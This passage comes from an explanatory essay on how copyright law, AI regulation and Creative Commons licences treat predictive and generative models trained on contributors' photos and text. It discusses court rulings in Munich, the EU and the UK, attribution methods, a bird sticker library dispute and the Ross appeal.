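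The court held that the mining exception covers generative training in principle. It permits the copies needed for analysis, such as converted files and backups, but not copies of works that remain in the model. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Taken literally, this could exclude most large generators, even for works they have not memorised, but it would hardly affect a species classifier.

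Suno also failed to show that it had accessed the recordings lawfully, because it had bypassed a YouTube restriction that stops listeners from downloading them. This part of the ruling would matter less for photos on public pages.

Suno can appeal. The Munich court also applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence, largely because the songs had reappeared in the outputs. The court could hear the claim about US training because of a special rule for collecting societies such as GEMA, so an individual photographer could not easily use the same strategy.

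### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of these disagreements, but its first generative AI case may leave the main one open. In that case, the Hungarian news publisher Like Company accuses Google of training Gemini on its articles and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. The judges heard the case in March 2026 and were still deliberating after Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Judges often follow an Advocate General's advice but do not have to.

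Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because Like Company was relying on a special right of press publishers that covers only online uses. He nevertheless gave his view that the mining exception generally permits training language models on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He accepted that training involves reproduction, contrary to Bonadio's main argument, but did not think the three-step test required a narrower exception.

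If the judges adopt this view, Article 4 will generally cover generators as well as classifiers. But Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional, and the judges may take his advice and say nothing about training. The appeal in Kneschke's case may then be the next chance for a high court to rule on the exception.

Szpunar said that developers training models may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and that they must respect opt-outs. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he accepted robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect, as a suitable way to opt out. Even a clause in a site's terms might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This need not contradict the Hamburg appeal ruling, because LAION copied Kneschke's photo in 2021, when software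 was much worse at interpreting ordinary language.

Szpunar also accepted Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites refuse the use of their pages for Gemini and still appear in Google's search results. An opt-out can therefore separate uses that the directive treats alike. A nature site could allow biodiversity researchers to analyze its pages but refuse generative training, as long as crawlers identify themselves and obey the site's instructions.

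It is less clear whether opt-outs give contributors any bargaining power. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends them as a compromise and argues that training need not be the main point of control, because copyright still applies to a model's outputs. But applying copyright to outputs does not protect photographers from market dilution. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is Szpunar's central economic premise. Individual photographers usually have even less bargaining power than publishers.

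Most of Szpunar's advice concerned retrieval. He thought a chatbot could infringe a publisher's right if it got past a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer followed an article's wording so closely that readers no longer needed the original. Restating the facts is allowed. Like Company's example may not meet his test for infringement. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the company's article reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and that Gemini's summary added a 25-metre pool the article had not mentioned.

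Naturalists who write identification remarks do not have the press publishers' right, so they would have to rely on ordinary copyright. Szpunar's opinion could still help them, because he rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to reuse any article they make freely accessible.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than the EU's copyright directive to treating predictive and generative models differently. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from mining, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027.

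A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ computing operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A species classifier of any size does not qualify, because it performs one narrow task. Its developer must still respect valid opt-outs under the copyright directive, but does not have to publish a training summary under the AI Act. Contributors may therefore find it harder to learn that their photos trained a classifier.

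Not every generator counts either. A small model that only draws birds may fall below the computing threshold or be too narrow. A platform that adapts somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act mainly concerned high-risk systems and left these two copyright duties unchanged. Fulfilling them does not give a provider permission to copy. Suno argued that it did, and the Munich court answered that the training summary exists to help copyright owners enforce their rights.

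### Getty Images and UK law

The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining does not distinguish between predictive and generative models, but it covers only noncommercial research. Since 2014, it has allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis in such research, and contracts cannot override this permission. A university could use the exception to study bird photos, but a company training a commercial classifier could not.

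In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court did not rule on whether commercial training was lawful. Getty had accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on its photos, but withdrew that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Getty was left arguing that Stable Diffusion's weights were an "infringing copy" because training them had involved copying its pictures. British law forbids importing such a copy for business purposes.

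Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, so downloading a model into the UK could count as importing one. But the model still had to be a copy, and she found that its weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025).

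The decision and the Munich rulings, which seem to conflict, were based on different evidence. GEMA showed that the models reproduced particular songs. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work. A photographer who could prove that a generator had memorised a particular photo might therefore have a better claim in London than Getty did.

Smith let Getty appeal, and in 2026 the case went to the Court of Appeal. If Getty's argument succeeds, it could also affect classifiers trained abroad, since their developers copy photos too. But the appeal cannot settle whether training in the UK is lawful, because Getty withdrew that claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) is therefore right that the appeal will provide limited answers.

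In December 2024 the UK government proposed a copyright exception for commercial mining with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option.

### One nature platform under three systems

Suppose a commercial nature platform trains a species identifier on members' photos, and two years later trains a general image generator on the same photos. Its licence from members covers neither use. No member has opted out, and the platform does all the training in the country whose law is being considered.

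| | Identifier | Image generator | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed | Usually allowed | Aiming to reproduce members' expression, or copying a dataset sold for analysis |
| EU | Allowed under Article 4 | Probably allowed, but not to the extent that it memorises photos | An opt-out, or a court that adopts Munich's stricter view of memorisation |
| UK | Needs permission | Needs permission | Noncommercial research, or training abroad |

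In the EU, a member who learns about the generator could opt out before the platform makes new copies to train it. The platform may not be able to use its old copies instead, because Article 4 lets it keep them only as long as mining requires. In Japan, opting out would make no difference unless the platform had promised to respect it.

If the platform trained both models in the United States, the High Court's ruling would allow it to import them into the UK, provided that neither contained copies of the photos. Importing the identifier would be safer, because members would find it very hard to prove that it had retained a photo.

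## What credit and licence conditions apply to each kind of model?

The platform in the last example had no licence from its members that covered training. Many photos, however, carry a public licence from Creative Commons. There are six of these licences, which combine four conditions:

- Attribution (BY): credit the creator, link to the licence and indicate any changes. All six licences include this condition.
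- NonCommercial (NC): do not use the work for commercial gain.
- NoDerivatives (ND): do not share adaptations of the work.
- ShareAlike (SA): share any adaptation under the same licence.

Creative Commons has offered its licences since 2002, mainly to people who want to republish or adapt one another's work. It takes some interpretation to apply them to a company that copies a photo, trains a model on it and never shows the photo to anyone.

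### When do the conditions bind?

The conditions of a Creative Commons licence, like those of any copyright licence, bind only people who need permission to use the work. According to Creative Commons' primer on AI training, a developer first has to work out whether copyright restricts the copying at all, given the exceptions in force. If it does, the NonCommercial condition covers every use that needs permission, starting with the first download. The Attribution, ShareAlike and NoDerivatives conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it.

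Suppose a company wants to train a commercial bird classifier on a robin photo under the CC BY-NC licence. In Japan, the copyright exception for analysis normally allows this regardless of the licence. The UK has no exception for commercial training, so the NonCommercial condition forbids it. If the photo were under CC BY instead, the company could train the classifier in the UK without crediting anyone, as long as it never published the photo or an adaptation. In the United States, whether the company needs the licence depends on whether the training is fair use.

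This timing favours classifiers, because a species name is neither the photo nor an adaptation of it, whereas a generated picture may be either.

Creative Commons also gives cautious advice to developers who want to follow the licences even where the law may not require it, and warns that they will probably do more than they have to. The table compares this advice with the legal minimum, assuming that the developer needs permission and that the model's published weights do not contain the photo.

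| Condition | Cautious practice for any model | Legal minimum for a classifier | Legal minimum for a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Link to the source of the dataset, and to the work itself if the system retrieves it | Credit any photo the app displays | The same, plus credit for any photo that an output reproduces or adapts |
| NonCommercial | No commercial gain at any stage, from copying to sharing the model | No commercial use, from the first copy | No commercial use, from the first copy |
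| NoDerivatives | Leave the work out of the training data | Do not display altered versions of the photo | The same, and do not share outputs that adapt it |
| ShareAlike | Put any shared model or output under the same licence | Put any altered photo the app displays under the same licence | The same, plus any output that adapts the photo |

### What each condition means in practice

The licences allow credit in any reasonable manner, and a link to the dataset may be enough for training. But a dataset citation doesn't name the individual photographers who granted the licences. The copy of iNaturalist's photos on Amazon has a notice, quoted in a reply to Jakob, that users must comply with each photo's licence.

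Nature platforms usually store a name and a licence with each photo, so a developer could publish a list of the names and licences for every photo used to train a model. The list for the 27 million photos behind one of iNaturalist's models would take up 2.7 gigabytes at 100 characters per photo. Few people would read it, but photographers could search it for their own names.

Giving credit is harder for developers who collect photos from the open web. As Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) points out, they may know only the address of a page that combines one person's text, another's comments and a third person's pictures. An iNaturalist observation also combines several people's contributions. Full compliance with a photo's licence would credit only the photographer, and not the members who supplied the species name, because no licence can require credit for a fact.

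The NonCommercial condition restricts a classifier as much as a generator, because it applies from the first copy, whatever the model outputs. iNaturalist's default licence includes this condition. The site's staff thought that letting companies use the photos would spread their benefits more widely, but suspected that most users disagreed. On the cautious reading, a university could train a classifier on these photos for research, but could not sell the model to a drone manufacturer.

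The NoDerivatives condition forbids only the sharing of adaptations, so it may matter less legally than the NonCommercial condition, even though it looks like the strictest. A company that trains a classifier on a NoDerivatives photo and publishes only species names has probably not broken it. The developer of a generator takes a greater risk, because nobody can tell in advance which photos the model will memorise. Cautious developers leave NoDerivatives photos out of training altogether.

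Contributors choose ShareAlike so that people who build on their work have to share the results in turn. Pl@ntNet's photos, for example, are under CC BY-SA. A company that followed the cautious advice would release a plant generator trained on them, and the pictures it generates, under the same licence. The company could not do this with a mixture of CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA photos, because no single licence satisfies both.

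The legal study *Share Alike and ML* examines why ShareAlike is hard to apply to AI under EU law. It is difficult to establish which steps in training and using a model are relevant to copyright, whether the results count as adaptations of the licensed works, and how the licence interacts with the exceptions for text and data mining. A company that relies on such an exception and keeps its model private may therefore have no obligation to the people who chose ShareAlike.

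### Would a stricter licence help?

The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* advises authors to act as if AI training requires their permission, because they can do nothing about it if it doesn't. By that reasoning, switching to a stricter licence might help authors who dislike AI training and can't harm them.

Creative Commons disagrees, because strict licences also block uses that the creator would welcome, such as translations. A NonCommercial licence, for instance, keeps a wildlife photo out of Wikipedia. Creative Commons also says that copyright law often permits AI training, so a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it. It reviewed the advice in its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* in September 2026, left it substantially unchanged, and still encourages people to choose the most flexible licence that suits them.

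This advice is sound for a photographer who worries only about training in a country with a broad copyright exception. It is less convincing in other cases. A NonCommercial licence could give a photographer a claim against a company that trains a model in the UK, and stricter terms also matter when someone redraws a photo and publishes the result.

### CC signals

Creative Commons proposed CC signals in June 2025 to let creators tell AI developers what they expected in return for the use of their work. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), creators could attach up to two of four conditions to a file: credit, a contribution to the creator in money or in kind, a contribution to the wider community that the developer benefits from, and use only in open-source models.

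Under the draft's minimum for credit, developers would cite the training dataset, and chatbots would link to any content they referred to in an answer. A photographer whose picture was used only to train a model could still go unnamed.

The draft relied on developers' goodwill. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts the criticism that preferences without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It also explains why the organisation did not add AI conditions to its existing licences. The licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and people may not call a work CC-licensed if they add their own restrictions. That rule lets anyone who finds a CC-licensed photo rely on the standard text. The people who use the licences also disagree about whether any control over AI beyond copyright is essential or a betrayal of open sharing.

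Creative Commons wants contributors to have better options than either opening their work to everyone or restricting all access. Its *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) criticises restrictive licences, bot blocking and paywalls because they treat all machine use alike. A nature site that blocks crawlers to keep out image generators may also keep out a university training a classifier to monitor rare frogs. The Google-Extended setting separates some uses, but it applies only to Google.

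Contributors cannot yet use the first legal tool in the framework. Creative Commons met open knowledge organisations in Chicago on November 2 and 3, 2026, to refine it. According to *cc signals*, Creative Commons plans to release an alpha version in early 2027.

Making the tool binding will be hard. Creative Commons opposes expanding copyright, and a copyright licence cannot bind a developer who doesn't need permission to use the work. A contract could bind people who accept it when they download a dataset, but not those who get the same photos elsewhere. For example, iNaturalist's ban on commercial training may not apply to the copies of its photos on Amazon.

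### Crediting the photos a system shows

Credit matters a great deal to contributors, whatever the law requires. Creative Commons mentions research suggesting that creators sometimes value credit more than payment, and most people who post wildlife photos would not be paid anyway.

An app can easily credit a photo it displays. Avicommons' *Your Source for Bird Thumbnails* offers developers a library of Creative Commons bird photos, each with its photographer's name and licence. An app could show one of these beside a classifier's suggestion, but the credit would go to the photographer of that example, not to the many people whose photos were used to train the model to recognise the species. Users could easily think it covers those contributors too.

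Generative systems can also credit what they retrieve. *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 Creative Commons article by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, explains that Anthropic's Claude divides the documents it finds into numbered pieces and links its claims to the pieces that support them. Pleias makes small models that write an answer and its supporting quotations together. This method is more flexible, but the quotations may not match the source exactly.

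Many systems attribute their sources poorly. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project, which found that leading language models with web search gave no attribution in more than 30% of responses. The researchers blamed design choices as well as technical limits, because the best systems showed that thorough attribution was possible.

Even a correct link may not identify the source that shaped the answer. A system asked how to recognise a striped rocket frog might answer mostly from what it learned in training, then cite a web page that happens to agree. The reader can check the claim, but the naturalist whose explanation the model learned from gets no credit.

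### Tracing an output to training examples

To credit the people whose work trained a model, a developer would need to know which examples affected an output. The obvious test is to remove one photo, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. iNaturalist took about four months to train one model on 27 million photos, so repeating the training once for each photo would take about nine million years.

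The test can also give the wrong answer when photos resemble each other. Suppose two friends take similar photos of the same rare bird. A classifier trained with either photo, or both, gives the right species a probability of 80%, while one trained with neither gives it only 20%. Removing one friend's photo doesn't change the probability because the other remains, so the test gives both friends zero credit for an improvement of 60 percentage points.

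Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging what each photo adds across different combinations. Each friend's photo adds 60 points if the model doesn't have the other and 0 if it does, so each friend gets 30. This is fairer, but it requires results for many more combinations. The number rises from four with two photos to more than a million with 20.

Researchers therefore estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. Influence functions, one family of methods, calculate how sensitive an output is to each training example. The exact calculation uses a table of how every weight in the model interacts with every other, and the table's size is the number of weights squared. A small classifier with 25 million weights would need a table of 625 trillion numbers. Hardinges and Bejan note that current models often have more than 3 trillion weights,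 which would need a table of more than 9 trillion trillion numbers, far too many to store.

Several shortcuts make the problem manageable. EK-FAC, which researchers at Anthropic have tried, replaces the table with a simpler approximation. Arnoldi iteration keeps only the table's most important directions. TracIn doesn't use the table and instead examines the weights at several points during training. TRAK treats the trained model as a simple linear one.

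According to Creative Commons, estimates of how much each example mattered can be fairly accurate for small, simple models but quickly become unreliable as models grow. Different methods may also disagree about the same example. This makes the estimates too unreliable for dividing up payments, and using them even for a public credit line would be risky.

A developer who finds an influential example may still not know who made it, because training data rarely includes an author's name. Nature platforms, however, know who took each photo, and a species classifier is much smaller than a leading text generator. Tracing is therefore most promising for models like iNaturalist's, whose contributors have complained least about credit.

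Lawmakers have concentrated on generative AI. California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets used to train any generative system they offer in the state. Neither this requirement nor the similar one in the EU's AI Act covers species classifiers. Summaries under either law may name only large sources, not individual contributors, and the EU lets companies withhold some details as trade secrets.

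### The bird sticker library

A dispute in November 2026 concerned a generative product that used photographers' work without training on it. According to ifanr's *10 亿 Token 开源万只假鸟， AI 伪科普正在「污染」下一代的常识* (2026), a scathing article on a Chinese technology site, an independent developer who couldn't code used AI tools to make stickers of all 11,064 living bird species in less than a week. The developer made them for their own birdwatching app and also released them for others to use.

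Image generators often get birds wrong without reference images. The developer therefore used a script to download photos from iNaturalist and Wikimedia Commons, arranged them in three-by-three grids, and gave the grids to a generator to redraw. The photos were references, not training data. The table shows the licences that ifanr reports for the photos, with the middle row calculated from the other figures.

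| Licence of the reference photos | Species | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open (CC0, CC BY or CC BY-SA) | 1,986 | 18% |
| NonCommercial, NoDerivatives or all rights reserved | 7,061 | 64% |
| None recorded | 2,017 | 18% |

Text and data mining exceptions suit this use less well than they suit training, because the developer wanted pictures of the same birds for people to look at. In the United States, a fair use defence would be harder to make because the stickers and the photos can both illustrate a species. If no exception applies, the developer needed permission, and each photo's licence terms matter.

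The developer could freely use the CC0 photos. The developer could not use the NonCommercial photos if the app was a commercial project, whatever the stickers looked like, because that condition covers the copying itself. For photos marked "all rights reserved", the developer had no public licence to rely on. Where the project recorded no licence, the developer could not know which conditions to follow.

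The remaining conditions depend on whether a sticker adapts a photo or only uses facts from it. A sticker based on nine photos might draw on all of them for the markings without copying any photo's composition. One based mainly on a single photo could resemble that photo much more closely.

A reference photo can directly affect the generated image, as it did with the peregrine falcon sticker. Birdwatchers noticed that the falcon's feet were too thin. According to ifanr, the developer found that the photographer had taken the reference photo from below, with feathers and branches hiding the feet. A script had removed the branches, and the generator had then filled in the missing parts.

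If a sticker does adapt a photo, releasing it under an open licence may not meet the photo's licence conditions. The developer first released the stickers under PolyForm Shield, which restricts use by competitors, and later switched to CC BY. Neither satisfies ShareAlike, which requires adaptations to carry the same licence as the original photo. CC BY also lets anyone sell the stickers, although the owners of the NonCommercial photos had not allowed commercial use.

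The developer may not be able to license much of the output. Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023) explains that a licence on a generated work covers only what the person contributed, and recommends CC0 when that contribution is small. ERCIM News argues that people cannot put a CC licence on an output at all without enough human input. Someone who uses a sticker may therefore owe the developer no credit under copyright, but could still face a claim from a photographer whose expression appears in it.

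The developer offered to remove a sticker within seven days if a photographer objected to the use of their photo. Members of a birdwatching forum on Reddit did not accept that an opt-out afterwards could excuse using the photos. Photographers would also have to search thousands of redrawn birds for traces of their own work. Removing a sticker from the library does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

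Crediting the photographers would have been much easier here than for photos used to train a model, because the developer could look up the falcon's reference photo instead of estimating the influence of millions of examples. A list of references beside each sticker would have named the photographers and let users check the drawing against real birds. Users had reason to check, because 3,388 stickers in the first release had scored below the project's own pass mark. The developer later rechecked the whole library with a different AI standard and announced that every sticker passed, but according to ifanr, no bird expert had systematically reviewed the library.

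The developer could also have used photos. Avicommons has pictures with credits for 10,185 species, about 91% of those on its list. Most of the pictures are under NonCommercial licences, so a commercial app could use Avicommons' pictures of only 2,620 species without further permission.

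## Is "predictive or generative" the right line to draw?

A rule that allows predictive training and restricts generative training fits neither the bird sticker dispute nor the Ross case. The sticker developer ran photographers' work through a generative model but did not train the model on it. Ross lost in court over a model that did not generate text. Some of Ross's supporters told the Third Circuit that drawing the line between predictive and generative AI is a mistake.

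### The attack in the Ross appeal

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists 22 briefs that outsiders filed in the appeal, ten for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters. Film studios and record companies supported Thomson Reuters. They don't sell legal research, so they presumably expected a ruling on a search engine to affect generative AI too.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae Randy Goebel and Larry Ullman*, Goebel and Ullman (2025) made the most direct attack on the split between generative and non-generative AI, calling it a "false distinction". They accused Bibas of assuming that only generative AI could be transformative. Goebel is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who has worked on AI and legal reasoning for 12 years, and Ullman writes programming books.

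That is a doubtful reading of Bibas. He noted that Ross's AI wrote nothing new, but he ruled against Ross on the question of purpose because it had built a competing research tool. The appeals court relied even less on the distinction between predictive and generative AI. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) mentioned that Ross's AI "would not create any new expression", but decided the case on Ross's attempt to compete with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

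Goebel and Ullman's main argument is that people can sort AI by its technology, capability, function or purpose, and that no single scheme is correct. They wrote that nobody would divide the animal kingdom into "horse" and "not horse". But laws often make divisions like that. A town that requires dogs to be on leads treats dogs differently from all other animals, which is sensible if dogs are the animals that bite people. A two-way split is bad only if it sorts by something irrelevant. Goebel and Ullman also use the predictive/generative split themselves, with separate entries for "generative" and "predictive" in their list of purposes.

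They then define "generative" so broadly that it covers almost everything. They include setting a timer with Siri, and machine learning in general, because it turns data into knowledge. They argue that Ross's AI was generative because it had built an expert "brain" before anyone typed a question. By that standard, the robin classifier is generative too. The word would no longer distinguish one kind of AI from another, and contributors would need a new word for models that write text or draw birds.

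The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, argued more carefully that nearly all AI models, including those for search and vision, go through the same intermediate training before they produce anything for the public. This is right about the copying, but it doesn't mean the law should treat predictive and generative uses alike, and the Foundation didn't propose that. Under its rule, the first fair use factor favours a developer who copies privately, for a purpose different from the original's expressive use, and takes no more than is reasonably necessary. The rule doesn't protect a product that shows users the source's prose or summaries derived from it.

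The Foundation illustrated its rule with two imaginary hiking apps. One extracts GPS routes from guidebooks and displays only the trails, while the other also republishes the guidebooks' descriptions and rankings. Only the first app satisfies the rule. Neither app has to use generative AI, so the rule depends on whether the author's expression reaches the user, not on whether the system is predictive or generative. A generator that drew new robins without copying anyone's photo could be treated the same way as a species classifier.

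The trails-only app could still ruin the guidebook's sales if most buyers wanted only the routes. The Foundation would disregard that loss because nobody owns a route. But a court that followed the Third Circuit would also ask whether the app and the book served the same purpose. The reasonable-necessity requirement is also a problem for Ross, because Ross did not need the headnotes.

According to LawNext's *No One Can Own the Law* (2025), the lawyer Abraham Kang and the engineer Kunal Patel argued in another brief that Bibas should have judged the conversion of text into numbers, not the resulting search tool. Classifiers and generators would then look almost identical in law, because both start with such a conversion. But that approach leaves out the products, which are what people complain about.

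### Models that do both jobs

The critics have better arguments based on how these systems are engineered. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that one model can do very different jobs. When Claude sorts customer support tickets, the surrounding software extracts a category from its reply, so customers see only a label. The same kind of language model can also write a lesson plan or rap lyrics. If a nature site used one to sort identifiers' remarks into helpful and unhelpful, the site would have a predictive product that runs on a generative model.

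Researchers can also turn an image generator into a classifier without changing its weights. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. They added noise to a photo and had the model predict the noise using different captions. Predictions tend to be more accurate when the caption fits the photo, so the caption with the smallest average error becomes the label. If the average error is 0.02 with "a European robin" and 0.05 with "a dunnock", the photo is labelled a robin. This method is much slower than an ordinary classifier, but it uses the same loss that was used to train the generator.

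A classifier can also be used to generate images. In 2015 Google engineers kept a classifier's weights fixed and adjusted an image's pixels to raise the score for a chosen object until a picture of it emerged. The generated dumbbells had arms attached, apparently because the training photos had usually shown someone lifting them. In the same year, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model, using only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. A species classifier is trained on many people's photos of each bird, so this technique would probably produce a generic robin rather than any one contributor's picture.

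Classifiers also help to build and run generators. CLIP, the model behind iNaturalist's photo search, learned to match pictures with captions. LAION used it to discard poorly matched pairs when compiling its training dataset, and the first public version of Stable Diffusion used part of a CLIP model to turn users' prompts into numbers. A nature site's classifier could similarly check whether scraped pictures labelled "robin" show robins.

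In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to steer an image generator. At each step from noise to picture, the classifier calculated which small pixel changes would make the chosen label more probable, and the program adjusted the picture that way. They had to train the classifier on noisy pictures, because one trained only on clean photos steers poorly in the early steps. The photos used to train such a classifier affect every image the system makes, even if the generator never trained on them.

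### Photos released for recognition, then used for generation

Datasets released for predictive AI have also been used to train generative models. For a 2019 competition in species classification, researchers released about 268,000 iNaturalist photos of 1,010 species. Rangwani, Bansal and colleagues later trained an image generator on that dataset (*NoisyTwins*, 2023). The competition's terms limited the photos to noncommercial research and education, but did not rule out training a generator for research.

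Their generator was a generative adversarial network, an older design than diffusion, in which two networks train against each other. One makes pictures, and the other is a classifier trained to tell real photos from generated ones. The network that makes the pictures never receives a real photo and improves by using the classifier's scores. A platform could therefore truthfully say it had fed members' photos only to a classifier, and still end up with an image generator.

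The Flickr collection behind IBM's face dataset also supplied CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on about 70 million Creative Commons pictures. Many of the photos had no useful captions, so the developers used another model to write them, which the Copyright Office cites as an example of how developers augment existing works. Some photographers may therefore have contributed to both face recognition and image generation by uploading a photo once and choosing one licence.

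### What is a promise of "classification only" worth?

A platform can make promises only about its own use of people's contributions, so those promises protect contributors most when nobody else has the data. Slack's customers keep their messages private, so Slack's decision not to train generators on them largely determines whether anyone does. A nature site that publishes its photos for researchers has much less control, because someone else could train a generator on the same photos even if the site kept its promise.

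A separate problem arises if a platform publishes the weights of a language model that it has used only to sort comments, because others could then use the model to generate text. The Copyright Office explains that anyone can share, retrain or deploy the "open" models released by companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Google, subject to any enforceable licence terms. People downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in one month.

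The danger is smaller with the weights of a dedicated species classifier, which cannot generate text or images by themselves. Somebody could still use them to filter a generator's training data, or retrain them for another purpose. iNaturalist avoids most of this risk by keeping its full models private and releasing only small ones.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict a general model to labelling by filtering requests and replies, although users sometimes get around such filters. A model whose final layer can only output species scores is safer than a text generator instructed to answer with a species name, even if the two look the same to users.

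Restricting access to the photos would make the promise more reliable, but would also prevent researchers from using them. A more honest promise would state separately what the platform will train, whether it will publish the weights, and who else can download the photos. Contributors could then see that "classification only" covers only what the platform will train.

### Why people keep the line anyway

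The line is easy to understand. Someone uploading a photo can tell a product that names birds from one that makes pictures of them, without sales figures or knowledge of neural networks. Most of the technical exceptions concern what people could do with a model's weights, and don't make it hard to tell what a particular product returns to its users.

The line also roughly separates products that can convey a contributor's expression from those that can't. A computer needs 17 bits (zeros or ones) to identify one of the 112,613 taxa in iNaturalist's January 2026 model. The robin photo takes up more than two million bits, even after being shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, so a species name can't contain it, however much the classifier has memorised. An image generator's output is large enough to contain a photo, so whether it reproduces somebody's work depends on its training and its filters.

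Contributors care about the line too, as the protests at iNaturalist showed, though some were also hostile to the outside developer's predictive drone model.

Opposing sides in the Ross appeal both distinguished the case from generative AI. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports that Thomson Reuters told the judges, "This is not a generative AI case." LawNext reports that trade associations for technology companies, on the other side, asked the court to leave issues specific to generative AI for other cases. Both had tactical reasons, since Thomson Reuters could win more easily if the judges thought the case was small, and the technology companies wanted to limit the damage if Ross lost. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) accepts that Ross's tool wasn't generative, but adds that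 "many of the fundamental questions are the same".

### Five other tests

Courts and contributors have been asking other questions about these systems all along, and each of them could serve as a dividing line.

One alternative test is whether the product replaces its source. Matthew Sag found Bibas's distinction between generative and non-generative AI "murky", and suggested that the real difference, if there was one, was that Ross had used Westlaw's product to build a direct competitor. On that view, the 2025 ruling might help chatbot developers, whose products compete less directly with most of the works they train on. But the test comes too late for contributors, who have to decide about their photos before anyone knows what the product will replace.

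JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use*, by the law firm BakerHostetler, makes a related distinction between small, single-purpose models and general-purpose ones. Ross trained on legal research material to provide legal research, whereas a large generator learns from billions of works on every subject. But a model's breadth doesn't reliably indicate what it replaces. A single-purpose species classifier replaces nobody's photos, while a general image generator can replace many.

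BakerHostetler also argues that developers of general models have to copy, because the models could not exist without the "entire internet", whereas Ross copied for convenience. CommonCanvas is evidence against this, at least for images. Its developers trained it on a small fraction of the usual number of pictures, all under Creative Commons licences, and reported quality comparable to Stable Diffusion 2.

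Another test is whether the contributors' expression reaches anyone, which is the basis of both Sag's theory and the Foundation's rule. BakerHostetler adds a precedent that it thinks lawyers have neglected, *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003). A company wanted property tax data that local governments kept in a copyrighted database format. Judge Richard Posner wrote that copying the format would be fair use if that was the only way to extract the data, because the company wanted the facts and would not sell copies of the program. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but it fits a species classifier well. However, this test does not account for market dilution or protect a person whose face is in the picture.

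For that person, what matters is whether the system identifies people. This test is already part of data protection law, and a model that conveys no expression can still meet it. The test is of little use for contributions that don't involve people, such as photographs of robins.

Contributors could also ask who controls the model. They can usually find out, and they can often tell from this whether their work has left the setting where they shared it. But control can change suddenly when a company is sold or publishes the model's weights, and a familiar platform can still treat its members badly.

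The remaining test is whether contributors benefit through a useful tool, credit or payment. It is the easiest test to abuse because almost any company can point to some benefit, but a small benefit doesn't amount to permission.

The table applies the five tests to six systems. The species identifier belongs to a nature site that trains it on members' photos. The plagiarism checker resembles Turnitin, the face matcher resembles Clearview's, and the legal search tool is Ross's. The text explainer is the one iNaturalist planned in 2025 to build on users' comments. The image generator is sold by an outside company.

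| System | Type | Replaces the source? | Conveys contributors' expression? | Identifies people? | Who controls it? | Do contributors benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species identifier | Predictive | No | No | Rarely | The site they use | Yes |
| Plagiarism checker | Predictive | No | Very little | Yes, it links essays to students | A company their school chose | Little |
| Face matcher | Predictive | No | Only if it shows the matching photos | Yes, that is its purpose | An outside company | No |
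| Legal search tool | Predictive | Yes | No | Not its purpose | A competitor | No |
| Text explainer | Generative | Partly, if people stop reading the comments | If it keeps their wording | Only if it names commenters | The site, with another company's model | Some do |
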